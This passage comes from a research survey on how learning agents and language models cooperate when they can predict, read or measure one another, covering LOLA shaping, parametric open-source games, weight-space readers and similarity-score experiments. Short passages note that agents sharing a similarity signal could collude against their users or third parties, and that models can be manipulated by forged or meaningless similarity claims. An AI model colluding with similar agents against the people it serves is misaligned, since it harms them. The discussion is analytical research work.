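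The formula shows how the decline begins. Each agent's coupling starts at about 0.86, so each gains by cooperating more. A naive learner cooperates more partly by forgiving predicted defections and partly by cooperating regardless of its prediction. Both changes lower its own coupling, and once that falls below one third, its opponent gains by defecting. Hutter gives the same explanation in terms of the policies, noting that against something close to ε-grounded FairBot, cooperating unconditionally is slightly better than playing ε-grounded FairBot. LOLA agents also became more forgiving than that program, but the shape term kept them using their predictions nearly all the time.

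### How far ahead the agents should look

Hutter tried seven look-ahead rates from 0.1 to 100, keeping the agents' actual learning rate at 1. For each rate, he ran 100 pairs of LOLA agents for 1,000 steps from random starting points. At the lowest rates, the agents behaved like naive learners and defected. Mutual cooperation became more common as the rate rose and was almost certain at about 3. It became less common at higher rates but remained the most likely outcome. Pairs of SOS agents, and mixed pairs of one LOLA and one SOS agent, produced very similar results.

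The best rate depends on the game's payoffs. Hutter used payoffs in the tens so that one agent's learning step would noticeably change the other's gradient. With payoffs a tenth as large, the agents would need a learning rate of 10 and a look-ahead rate of 30 to make the same updates.

In the dilemma, a principal gains no advantage by choosing a rate that makes its agent look further ahead than the other. A LOLA agent with a rate of 3 averaged 29.4 against an agent with a rate of 1, which averaged 29.6. Two agents with a rate of 3 averaged 29.8 each, close to the 30 for full cooperation, while two with a rate of 30 averaged 23.9. A rate of about 3 was close to the best choice against every opponent Hutter tried, so principals who choose rates selfishly would still end up with agents that cooperate.

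The cooperating agents still learn different strategies. At a look-ahead rate of 1, both learned to cooperate after predicted cooperation, but the agent with the higher final payoff often defected when it ignored its prediction. The other agent ignored its prediction more often and forgave more. Hutter suggests that one agent drifts towards unconditional cooperation, the other takes some advantage of this, and the shape term stops the drift before it goes far. Small differences in the starting parameters determine which agent takes which role. The average payoffs were close, at 29.2 and 28.7, but they kept fluctuating, which Hutter takes as a sign that the agents were still trying to exploit each other.

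Because copying a prediction resembles tit-for-tat, Hutter repeated the experiment with an iterated dilemma and no predictions. Mutual cooperation was again the most likely outcome at look-ahead rates between about 1 and 10. But a player in the iterated game can respond to its own last move as well as its opponent's, and it receives a payoff in every round, whereas agents that predict each other receive a single payoff, for their final action. The one-shot result therefore shows that agents can learn conditional cooperation without any earlier moves to reward or punish. Every cooperative pair also used opponent shaping, so the result doesn't show that ordinary learning finds this policy.

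### Chicken rewards the agent that commits

Mutual prediction helped much less in the game of chicken, where naive learners average 20 because one swerves and the other goes straight. With LOLA, both agents swerving became the most common outcome at some intermediate look-ahead rates, but the results with SOS never differed clearly from those of naive learners.

When the rates differed, one LOLA agent could often make the other swerve. The table gives the row agent's average payoff over 100 runs.

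| Row agent's look-ahead rate | Opponent's rate 1 | Opponent's rate 3 | Opponent's rate 10 | Opponent's rate 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| **3** | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| **10** | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| **30** | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

A rate of 3 was best or statistically tied for best in every column, but two principals who both choose it get only 21.2 each, about what naive learners would get. Looking further ahead usually gave worse results. For example, an agent with a rate of 10 swerved every time against an agent with a rate of 1, which went straight. Hutter attributes this to the assumption that the opponent will keep following its current gradient, which becomes less accurate the further ahead the agent looks.

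SOS agents could exploit each other too. An agent with a rate of 3 learned to ignore its prediction and go straight, which made an agent with a rate of 1 swerve every time. This resembles a driver in a game of chicken visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

First-order LOLA, like first-order SOS, gave the worst results. At high look-ahead rates, both agents went straight and got −30 each, which never happened to naive learners. When Hutter removed the predictions and had the agents play chicken repeatedly, both swerved more often than in the one-shot game with predictions, over a wide range of rates.

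Giving up shaping also has a drawback. Hutter also tested the ultimatum game, without predictions and with an uneven split that gives the proposer eight dollars and the responder two. A naive responder learns to accept two dollars because it is better than nothing, so the proposer has no reason to be fair. A LOLA responder sometimes learns to refuse, which pushes the proposer towards the even split. An SOS responder never moves towards refusing, because with only one parameter its update must have the same sign as LookAhead's. However, the same shaping that helps a LOLA responder get a fair offer can also lead two agents to hold out against each other until they crash.

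### Fixing the coupling in advance

In Hutter's model, agents learn how strongly to respond to each other. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, instead fix the strength of the response and ask what naive learners do. Each player has one parameter, *x* for the first and *y* for the second, which it can set anywhere between −5 and 5. The players then cooperate with these probabilities:

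*p* = σ(*x* + γ*y*)  and  *q* = σ(*y* + γ*x*)

Here σ is the sigmoid and γ is the coupling (not the discount factor from the previous section). At γ = 0, each player's behaviour depends only on its own parameter, as in an ordinary game. At higher values, raising *x* makes both players more cooperative. Each player learns by following the gradient of its own payoff, without modelling the other's learning. But when γ > 0, changing *x* immediately changes *q*, so the naive gradient includes that effect.

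With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first player's payoff is again 1 + 4*q* − *p* − *pq*. It falls at the rate 1 + *q* as *p* rises, and it rises at the rate 4 − *p* as *q* rises. The slope of the sigmoid is *p*(1 − *p*) for the first player and *q*(1 − *q*) for the second. The gradient with respect to *x* is therefore:

−(1 + *q*) × *p*(1 − *p*) + γ × (4 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)

The direct term, on the left, is what a player loses by cooperating more, and the cross term, on the right, is what it gains by making the opponent cooperate more. When both parameters are zero, both players cooperate half the time, so the direct term is −1.5 × 0.25 = −0.375 and the cross term is 3.5 × 0.25 × γ = 0.875γ. Learning initially moves towards cooperation if the coupling γ exceeds 0.375/0.875 = 3/7, or about 0.43.

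The same calculation works for other symmetric games. Let *T* be the payoff for exploiting the opponent, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for being exploited. At the midpoint, the direct term is proportional to *R* + *S* − *T* − *P* and the cross term to γ × (*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*). As long as *R* + *T* is greater than *P* + *S*, the threshold is:

(*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*) / (*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*)

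In Hutter's prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is 20/60, or one third, the same value that determined whether his naive learners gained by cooperating. For their other three games, Todorov and colleagues get thresholds of 0 in a stag hunt, 1/7 in chicken and 5/7 in a harsher prisoner's dilemma, where exploiting the other player yields 6 and mutual defection yields 2.

They checked the formula in all four games at 100 coupling values between 0 and 1.5, with 20 random starts for each. The average cooperation rate passed one half at almost exactly the predicted couplings. Each run began near the midpoint and took only 600 small steps. At a coupling of 0.5 in the ordinary dilemma, the parameters can move by at most about 0.4 in that many steps, so the match confirms only the initial direction of learning and not its final outcome.

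### How much coupling full cooperation needs

If both players cooperate with the same probability *p*, a player benefits from cooperating more only if the coupling exceeds (1 + *p*)/(4 − *p*). This threshold increases as the players become more cooperative.

| Both players' probability of cooperating | Direct term | Cross term | Coupling needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | 0.25 |
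| 0.50 | −0.375 | 0.875γ | 0.43 |
| 0.67 | −0.370 | 0.741γ | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | −0.171 | 0.279γ | 0.61 |
| Near 1 | Near 0 | Near 0 | 0.67 |

Near full cooperation, a player gains 2 points for each unit of extra defection (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 points for each unit by which the opponent cooperates less. The coupling must therefore exceed 2/3 for extra defection to lower the player's score. Tit-for-tat and ε-grounded FairBot have the same threshold with these payoffs.

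A coupling of 0.5 is above the midpoint threshold but below this one. Learning first moves the players towards cooperation, but if their parameters remain equal, it stops when both cooperate two thirds of the time. This balance is unstable, because if one player starts slightly more cooperative than the other, the gap widens. With parameters limited to between −5 and 5, the more cooperative player ends up cooperating about 92 per cent of the time and the other about 8 per cent. The more cooperative player then gets only about 0.3. It could get almost 1 by choosing a very low parameter, but every small step in that direction makes it worse off.

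A coupling just above 2/3 prevents small deviations from full cooperation, but large ones can still increase a player's payoff. Todorov and colleagues test for this by fixing the opponent's parameter at 5 and trying every value of the player's own. At a coupling of 0.7, the player gains about one point by deviating. For example, a parameter of −4.7 gives it a payoff of 3.96 instead of 3, because it cooperates only 23 per cent of the time while the opponent still cooperates 85 per cent of the time. Full cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium at 0.7, but it is at 1.5, the value in their main experiment.

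### Who sets the coupling?

Cooperation at high couplings may result more from the designer's choice of function than from transparency. At a coupling of 1, both players cooperate with the same probability, *p* = σ(*x* + *y*). The payoff is then 1 + 3*p* − *p*², exactly as when one set of parameters controls both players. Naive learners that share parameters in this way cooperate even if they see nothing of each other. At a coupling of 1.5, when both players are equally cooperative, changing a player's parameter affects the opponent's behaviour more than its own.

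The function also excludes the policies that would test cooperation most severely. At a coupling of 1.5, a player whose opponent has a parameter of 5 cooperates at least 92 per cent of the time, even if it sets its own parameter to −5. In a program game, a principal can always submit a program that ignores its input and defects. The equilibrium here holds only among players that can neither ignore their opponent's parameter and defect nor display a cooperative parameter and then act differently.

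A fixed coupling can still be realistic if something outside the players' control sets it. For example, two principals might rent the same model and adjust only a few of its settings. The result then applies to their choice of settings, but it doesn't explain why either would pick a model that responds to the other.

Todorov and colleagues went some way towards answering the objection by letting the players learn the coupling. In this version, a player's probability of cooperating is:

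σ(α × own parameter + β × opponent's parameter + the output of a small neural network)

The network receives only squares and products of the parameters, so it has no effect on the gradient at the midpoint. The ratio β/α replaces γ, and the same threshold applies. When the researchers fixed the ratio at 1.5, the results matched those of the simple model. When the players learned α, β and the network's weights as well as their own parameters, they reached cooperation if they started with α = 1 and β = 1.5, but did not reliably do so in five runs of 1,000 steps if both started at zero.

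The failure from a cold start resembles that of Hutter's naive learners. A player's β changes only its own behaviour, so the gradient of its payoff doesn't account for how becoming responsive would make cooperation worthwhile for the opponent. In the successful runs from a warm start, the players may have kept the coupling because learning stalled rather than because they gained from it. They learned α and β twenty times more slowly than their parameters, and once both cooperate almost every time, the sigmoid is nearly flat, so the gradient that would erode the coupling almost disappears.

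Todorov and colleagues call the model idealised because it assumes full access to parameters, two symmetric players and a single round. It shows how much coupling naive learners need before they cooperate. Hutter's LOLA agents, which started with almost no coupling, are better evidence that agents can build it themselves, although each agent had perfect predictions and only four parameters.

### Why large networks are hard to read

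Neither model involves one large network reading another. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, call the obstacle to this a "representational bottleneck". They argue that feeding one network's weights to another takes too much computation, and that the weights have no clear meaning as input because many sets of weights produce the same behaviour. They use source code instead of weights.

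The size problem is worst when each network reads the other's weights. The repeated-game networks that Crayton's language model read had 1,218 weights. An ordinary network that takes all of these as input and has 32 neurons in its first layer needs 38,976 weights in that layer. A second network that reads the first in the same way needs about 1.25 million. Two such networks can't read each other, because each would have to be at least 32 times the size of the other. Sequence models avoid this by applying the same weights to every part of the input, but the input is still as long as the opponent's full list of weights.

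Reordering a network's hidden neurons doesn't change its behaviour, and a layer of 32 can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. In networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones has no effect on behaviour either. Two agents with identical policies can therefore look completely different to a reader that hasn't learned to ignore such changes.

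Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*. They trained readers to recognise which of six shapes a small network encoded, then reordered and rescaled the network's neurons without changing the encoded picture. The table gives the percentage of 120 test networks whose shape each reader recognised.

| Reader | Original weights | Reordered and rescaled |
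|---|---|---|
| Uses summary statistics of the weights | 96.7 | 24.2 |
| Ignores the order of the neurons | 96.7 | 20.0 |
| Ignores order, trained on altered copies too | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Ignores order, with the scale standardised first | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Queries the network's outputs | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time, so two readers that seemed almost perfect had learned very little that survived a harmless change. Standardising the scale fixed the problem for shapes, but removing irrelevant differences isn't always enough. One reader of networks that encoded handwritten digits was right only 38.7 per cent of the time, even though it received everything it needed to reconstruct the picture, in standardised form. When the researchers reconstructed the picture for the reader, its accuracy rose to 81.5 per cent.

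Language models did better with the altered weights. Astra's accuracy fell from 88.3 to 81.1 per cent, and Sol's from 86.7 to 79.4. Both models often gave different answers to the same input, so with only three answers per version, Cha and colleagues couldn't establish that the change in weights had altered the pattern of answers.

These networks encode pictures, but errors of this kind would do more harm in a game. An agent might defect against a cooperative partner because training had arranged the partner's weights in an unfamiliar way. A principal could also search through equivalent versions of a defecting network until it found one that the reader mistook for a cooperator.

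### Networks built to process weights

Other researchers design readers specifically for this kind of input. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) review the field in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, and *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) describes several designs. Aviv Navon and colleagues built layers that treat every ordering of the neurons alike, and Allan Zhou and colleagues extended the approach to networks that process images. Another method, SANE, divides a larger network's weights into windows and processes them piece by piece.

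A language model can also learn to read weights with special training. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes fine-tuning a three-billion-parameter model to predict what small transformers would compute. The researchers gave it a different transformer at every training step so it couldn't memorise any of them. At first, its accuracy stuck at 45 per cent because it had found a shortcut that avoided processing the weight matrices. After the researchers broke the calculation into separate steps, accuracy rose to 99 per cent on new transformers. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* points out that this system passed some of the steps to ordinary code, so its success doesn't show that a general-purpose model can do the same unaided.

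Even a very accurate reading of an opponent's parameters may not be enough to predict how it will play. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write the weights of policy networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. All 18 policies in his main test completed their task with the highest possible probability. In another test, one network chose an optimal action in 98.4 per cent of the states in a data set but violated its safety requirement every time. Gross found the fault with a model checker, a program that runs the network in every state it can reach and calculates the exact probability of success. The checker examines only behaviour, so its results stay correct however the neurons are reordered or rescaled. However, his largest environment had only 16,496 states.

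None of these readers plays against the network it reads. An agent that did would have to interpret its opponent's weights, choose a response and learn from the result while those weights changed and perhaps came to depend on the agent's own.

### Querying a policy instead of reading its weights

*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) trains neural networks against an opponent that examines them but isn't given their weights. This opponent, called the detective, learns to maximize its payoff against whichever agent it faces. To make the detective adaptable, the researchers train it against many earlier versions of the agent, with a little random noise added to their parameters.

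In the Coin Game, the detective queries the agent by simulation. For each move the detective could make, it simulates the next few steps of the game 16 times, making that move first and then moving at random. The average results show how the agent tends to respond, and the detective's network uses them to choose a real move. These results depend only on the agent's behaviour, so the arrangement of its neurons doesn't matter.

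The agent then learns by differentiating through the detective. Its gradient has the usual term, which makes profitable actions more likely, and a second term for how changing the agent's parameters would change the detective's moves. The second term is the cross term from the parametric games, with a trained network in place of a fixed coupling. It also rewards the agent for answers that make the detective cooperate, even if they are a poor guide to how the agent plays. The detective's own training counteracts this, because a detective that relies on misleading answers gets a lower payoff.

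LOLA and POLA look only a few learning steps ahead, whereas the detective approximates an opponent that has finished learning. Aghajohari and colleagues tested whether this difference mattered by pairing agents with a search program that looked for the most profitable reply to each agent. The program cooperated fully with agents trained by Best Response Shaping, but it exploited POLA agents, earning more than it would have by cooperating. The table gives the agents' average returns in the Coin Game.

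| Agent | With a copy of itself | Against an opponent that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Best Response Shaping | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| POLA | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| Always cooperates | 0.34 | −0.31 |

Best Response Shaping agents cooperated more with themselves, while POLA agents defended better against defectors. The comparison covers only three training runs of Best Response Shaping and six of POLA.

The cooperation between copies came from a training term that Aghajohari and colleagues added, not from the detective. In this term, the agent plays itself, with the same parameters controlling both sides, which they prove is equivalent to two players sharing their rewards. Without the term, agents learned something close to extortion and didn't cooperate with themselves. In a six-round iterated dilemma, they defected on the first move and then copied the opponent, whereas agents trained with the term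 learned ordinary tit-for-tat.

The method also avoids the hardest part of mutual transparency, since only the detective examines its opponent. The researchers discard the detective after training, and the finished agent acts only on the history of play.

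## Cooperating on a measure of similarity

An agent doesn't have to read or query its opponent if something else compares the two policies and passes on the result. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein, Grosse, Conitzer and Foerster study agents that see only a single noisy number measuring how different their policies are. Each principal submits a policy that maps this number to an action, and the agents then play one round.

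### How a threshold can sustain cooperation

The simplest useful policy has one parameter, a threshold. The agent cooperates if its signal is at or below the threshold and defects otherwise. In the paper's main example, the signal is the gap between the two agents' thresholds plus noise. Each agent gets its own noise, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose one agent's threshold is 1/2 and the other's is 3/4. The gap is 1/4, so the agent with the lower threshold cooperates when its noise is at most 1/4, which happens a quarter of the time. The other cooperates when its noise is at most 1/2, which happens half the time.

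If both thresholds are 1, there is no gap between them, the noise never exceeds the threshold, and both agents always cooperate. Suppose one principal deviates in the milder dilemma, where a lone defector gets 4. An agent then gets 1 for defecting, plus 3 if its opponent cooperates. If the principal lowers its threshold by *d*, both agents' signals rise by *d*. Its own agent's probability of cooperating falls by 2*d*, because its threshold is lower and its signal is higher. The opponent's probability falls by *d*, because only its signal has changed. The deviating principal gains 2*d* from its agent's extra defection but loses 3*d* from the opponent's, so it is worse off by *d*.

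| Deviator's threshold | Deviator cooperates | Opponent cooperates | Deviator's payoff | Payoff if a lone defector gets 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.90 | 3.08 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 | 3.13 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Raising the threshold above 1 doesn't help either, because the deviator still always cooperates, while the gap makes the opponent defect more. Two thresholds of 1 are therefore an equilibrium in the milder dilemma, but not in the usual one, where a principal does best by lowering its threshold to 0.75. The difference is due to the coupling, which is 1/2 because the opponent's cooperation falls half as fast as the deviator's. Near full cooperation, the milder dilemma requires a coupling of 1/3 and the usual one requires 2/3.

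In the milder dilemma, any two equal thresholds between 0 and 1 also form an equilibrium. Two agents with thresholds of 1/2 cooperate only half the time, yet neither principal gains by changing only its own threshold. If both thresholds are zero or lower, both agents always defect, which is also an equilibrium.

The noise helps because it makes the opponent's response gradual, so even a small deviation is penalized. Without noise, a principal facing a threshold of 1 could choose 0.4. The gap would be 0.6, so its own agent would defect while the opponent still cooperated, and the principal would get 4. The distribution of the noise matters, but the amount doesn't, because principals can scale their thresholds to match. If the noise has no upper limit, no equilibrium is fully cooperative. In a still harsher dilemma, where cooperating gives the opponent 2 instead of 3, each agent cooperates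 at most half the time in equilibrium if the noise follows a bell curve.

### Which outcomes a similarity signal allows

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these games, assuming that principals can submit any threshold policy. Such a policy now consists of one strategy for signals up to the threshold and another for higher signals. A pair of strategies can then occur in equilibrium, under some measure of difference, exactly when each player gets at least its minimax payoff. Agents that read each other's full programs can reach the same range of outcomes, so in principle a single number is enough, even if it can only be 0 or 1.

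The proof relies on a measure built around the agreed policies. It gives 0 if both principals submit those policies and 1 if either submits anything else, and the policies punish the opponent when the measure is 1. This also makes unequal agreements possible, such as one agent always cooperating while the other defects a third of the time. But the measure for that agreement gives 0 for two policies that behave differently and can give 1 for a policy and its exact copy, so it hardly measures difference. The theorem shows that a suitable measure exists but leaves open whether a natural one would work.

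A uniqueness theorem excludes lopsided deals, but it needs stricter conditions. The game must be symmetric, and each player's payoff must be the sum of one term that depends only on its own action and another that depends only on the opponent's. The measure must treat the players alike, and no policy may look more similar to a given policy than an exact copy does. High signals must also be uninformative, meaning that a principal can have its agent play any strategy while looking as different from the opponent as the measure allows.

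Under these conditions, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium where no other equilibrium would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. The main idea of the proof is that a principal who gets less than the other could submit a copy of the other's policy. Hutter's dilemma meets the condition on payoffs, but the dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 doesn't, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, since mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

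The paper gives counterexamples in which a condition fails. If two players who cooperate must also settle who gets 3 and who gets 1, similarity leads them to cooperate but does not determine the split. If high signals are informative, a principal can punish similarity by having its agent act selfishly and do even more damage to any opponent that looks similar. The opponent then does best to look different and accept a poor payoff. If only one of two identical agents sometimes gets a false reading that they differ, it defects more often than the other and gets a higher payoff because its information is worse.

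### A one-shot dilemma that takes skill to play

Most of the complex dilemmas in multi-agent learning last for many moves, so agents can cooperate through reciprocity. To rule out reciprocity, Oesterheld and colleagues built a high-dimensional one-shot dilemma. Only similarity can sustain cooperation in it, but a neural network has to learn how to cooperate.

An agent's action is a function that turns ten input numbers into three outputs. Two fixed functions made from sine waves represent pure cooperation and pure defection. An agent loses points for the distance between its own function and pure defection, and for the distance between its opponent's function and pure cooperation. When these distances equal the distance between the two fixed functions, the first loss is 1 point and the second is 5. Smaller distances give smaller losses. Mutual cooperation therefore gives each agent −1 and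 mutual defection −5, while a lone defector gets 0 and its opponent −6.

Each policy is a network with about 9,000 parameters that takes the similarity signal and the ten inputs. To calculate the signal, the researchers run both networks on the same 50 test inputs, average the distance between their outputs, and add noise of up to 0.1. The signal depends only on the networks' outputs, so reordering or rescaling their neurons doesn't affect it.

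### Pretraining against copies and random policies

The researchers first trained pairs of networks from random starting points. In turn, each network followed the gradient of its own payoff while the other stayed fixed. All 26 runs ended in or near mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. That is slightly worse than −5 because the networks hadn't learned to defect perfectly.

They then added a pretraining stage called Cooperate against Copies and Defect against Random (CCDR). Each network trains separately to maximise the sum of its payoffs against an exact copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. The signal is zero against a copy, where cooperating gives the higher payoff, and high against a random network, where defecting does. Pretraining takes about 30 seconds per network on a laptop, and in all 28 runs it produced a policy that cooperates at low signals and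 moves towards defection as the signal rises.

After pretraining, the researchers trained the two networks against each other in turns, as before. The networks settled into partial cooperation in 26 of the 28 runs. The average payoff over all runs was about −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The two networks' final payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, which fits the uniqueness theorem.

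The cooperation during pretraining isn't surprising, because the same parameters control both copies. Cooperation in the later stage is better evidence, because two separate networks each pursue their own payoff and still cooperate to some extent. To check whether the networks had reached an equilibrium, the researchers made 10,000 small random changes to each one. In 25 of the 26 successful runs, none of these changes improved the network's payoff, and in the other run three did. Just after pretraining, nearly half of such changes improved it. The test covers only small changes, so a principal might still gain by submitting a very different network.

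### Why cooperation is hard to start and partly disappears

Oesterheld and colleagues attribute the failure without pretraining to a bootstrapping problem. A policy that cooperates with similar opponents and defects against others is the best response to itself. But if the opponent isn't yet using such a policy, the best response is to defect, and an agent gains nothing by using the signal. In this game, an agent is also very unlikely to find the cooperative function by chance. Hutter's naive learners had the same problem with perfect predictions of each other, so a simpler signal doesn't remove it.

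Pretraining gets past this obstacle. The networks cooperate almost fully when it ends, but they quickly become less cooperative once they train against each other. The researchers suspect this is because random networks are too easy to tell from copies. A network can tell them apart and still cooperate with opponents that differ from it quite a lot, so an opponent can defect a little more without much punishment.

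A simplified model in the paper's appendix shows how steep the response has to be. Suppose that an agent always cooperates at a signal of zero, that its probability of cooperating falls in a straight line as the signal rises, and that it reaches zero at a signal of *a*. Noise adds up to ε to the signal. The measure compares the two policies at every signal from 0 to *K*, and each agent's cooperation is worth *G* to its opponent and costs it 1. Two such agents are in equilibrium only if:

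1 + *aK*/ε ≤ *G*

The left side grows with *K* because two near-copies see only signals between 0 and about ε. A deviator can defect more in that narrow range and behave normally everywhere else, which barely changes a measure that averages over a wider range. With *G* = 5 and ε = 0.1, agents that stop cooperating at a signal of 0.2 can tolerate a *K* of up to 2, but agents that stop at 0.5 can tolerate only 0.8. A good measure should therefore test how policies act in the situations they will face.

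### LOLA without pretraining

LOLA could in principle solve the bootstrapping problem, because it rewards an agent for influencing what its opponent learns. Oesterheld and colleagues tried 128 combinations of learning rate, look-ahead rate and version of LOLA, running each from five random starts for 30,000 steps without pretraining. They then switched the agents to ordinary learning in turns to see whether the cooperation would last.

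A few runs succeeded as clearly as those with pretraining and produced similar policies, but the results often depended on the random start. Six of the 128 combinations produced some cooperation by the end of the LOLA stage in at least three of five runs. The researchers ran each of these another 20 times. The most successful one gave both agents payoffs above −5 in 12 runs, averaging −3.58 in those runs. Two combinations passed the same test after the switch to ordinary learning. In another 20 runs each, they succeeded 13 and 12 times, both averaging about −4.3 in the successful runs.

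Payoffs often jumped sharply from one LOLA step to the next, and agents that had learned to cooperate sometimes unlearned it while still using LOLA. Stopping a run a little earlier could turn a success into a failure. LOLA can produce cooperation based on similarity, but in this game pretraining did so far more reliably.

### Giving language models a similarity score

Language models don't need to learn how to use such a signal, since a prompt can explain it. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models that another agent's decision-making was X% similar to theirs, with X ranging from 0 to 100. The models then played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player received 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 3 and the cooperator 0. The researchers sampled each decision ten times.

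Without a score, every model but the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, six of the nine models moved from full defection at 0 per cent to full cooperation at between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, including 100 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80 per cent, in 70 per cent of its decisions, and went back to defecting at higher scores. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout.

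Many of the models that cooperated treated the score as the probability that the other agent would make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues turn this reasoning into an equilibrium concept. Suppose both agents cooperate, and one considers defecting, assuming that the other will also switch with probability *b*. Its expected payoff from defecting is *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3, or 3 − 2*b*. Cooperating pays 2, so it should cooperate if *b* is at least 1/2. When the researchers added 3 points to the value of the other player's cooperation, this threshold fell to 1/5, and the models that responded to the score also began cooperating at lower scores.

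This differs from the reasoning behind the threshold policies, where a principal that submits a less cooperative policy raises the signal and the opponent reacts to it. A language model's score is already fixed when it makes its choice, so defecting changes neither the score nor the other agent's action. The model has reason to cooperate only if its choice is evidence of what the other agent will choose, which depends on whether the score measures anything relevant.

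Kundu and colleagues told five models that the similarity score came from one of ten sources, including moral dilemmas, personality tests, exam questions, and random coin tosses or die rolls. The source made little difference to how much most of them cooperated. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised that scores based on coin tosses or die rolls meant nothing, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when such a score was 100 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

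### Who could measure similarity?

Kundu and colleagues obtained real scores for five models in two ways, by comparing the models' answers and by asking one model to judge another. In the comparisons, the score was usually the share of questions on which two models agreed. In the judgements, a model read the other's answers and reasoning, but not its own answers, and estimated how similar the two models were. The models then played the dilemma with these scores. The table gives their average payoffs, on a scale from 1 for mutual defection to 2 for mutual cooperation.

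| Source of the score | Measured agreement | One model's judgement of the other |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality test | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Questions about Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models' answers to the exam questions differed so much that the models almost always defected when given measured similarity scores. When they judged their own similarity instead, they rated themselves as similar and cooperated. Neither kind of score shows that two models would make the same choice in a dilemma. A model that cooperates whenever the score is high will lose to GPT-5.4 mini, which defects at every score.

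Another option is to compare the models' internal representations. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, gave 23 open-weight models the same texts and measured how similarly the models' layers represented those texts. They then had all 276 pairs, including each model with itself, play several games. More similar pairs cooperated better. In a word-guessing game, the number of correct guesses rose by about 66 per cent from the least to the most similar pairs. But the agents never saw the measure, and three of the four cooperation games had five rounds, so reciprocity could have played a part. Similarity in the early layers predicted cooperation best, which Potter and colleagues take as a sign that shared vocabulary and meanings matter most, though two models can share those and still follow different strategies.

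A shared developer is even weaker evidence of similarity. The least similar pair in that experiment was two sizes of Gemma 3. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that cooperation varies between providers and between generations of models.

Agents could also estimate similarity themselves from each other's behaviour, which would make a trusted mediator unnecessary. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a theory of agents that treat their own choices as evidence about others that function similarly. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents built on foundation models consistently reached stable cooperation in simple dilemmas when they planned optimally, and attributes this cooperation to inferred similarity.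 Because agents infer similarity from past behaviour, an opponent could imitate an agent for a while and then defect.

### Faking likeness

A principal can try to forge the signal. Oesterheld and colleagues model a forgery that makes the opponent see a difference of zero if it succeeds and goes unnoticed if it fails. Suppose the opponent's threshold is 1 and a principal submits an agent that always defects. In the dilemma where a lone defector gets 4, the principal gets 4 if the forgery succeeds and 1 if it fails, while cooperating reliably gets 3. The principal therefore does better by forging if the forgery succeeds more than two thirds of the time. In general, cooperation survives only if the chance of failure times *G*, the value of the opponent's cooperation, is at least 1. (The paper prints 0 instead of 1, but that condition would always hold.) A signal can therefore support cooperation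 without being perfectly secure, and it can be less secure when cooperation is worth more.

A label that isn't tied to the policy doesn't protect cooperators from defectors. If each principal can choose any label and any policy for its agent, a defector can copy the cooperators' label, and both agents defect in every equilibrium. In simulations of evolving populations, groups that share a label can still cooperate for a while. Defectors with the same label then take over, and another cooperative group forms around a new label.

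A model's name is a label of this kind, and language models react to it. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, falsely told models that they were playing a 20-round public goods game against themselves. The models' average contributions rose or fell by up to about four points out of ten, depending on their instructions. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name every round.

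Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that came from coin tosses or die rolls. An attacker might be able to exploit models like these just by claiming to be similar to them, without having to deceive a measuring system. Kundu and colleagues warn against using scores that agents can't verify, and Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, lists resistance to manipulated inputs as a question for further tests. Similar agents could also use a genuine signal of their similarity to collude against their users or third parties.

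## Language models that read each other's programs

A policy's source code specifies what the policy will do, whereas a similarity score measures only how alike two policies are. Because language models can write and understand code, researchers can now run program games as experiments instead of only analysing handwritten programs.

### Why code is easier to read than weights

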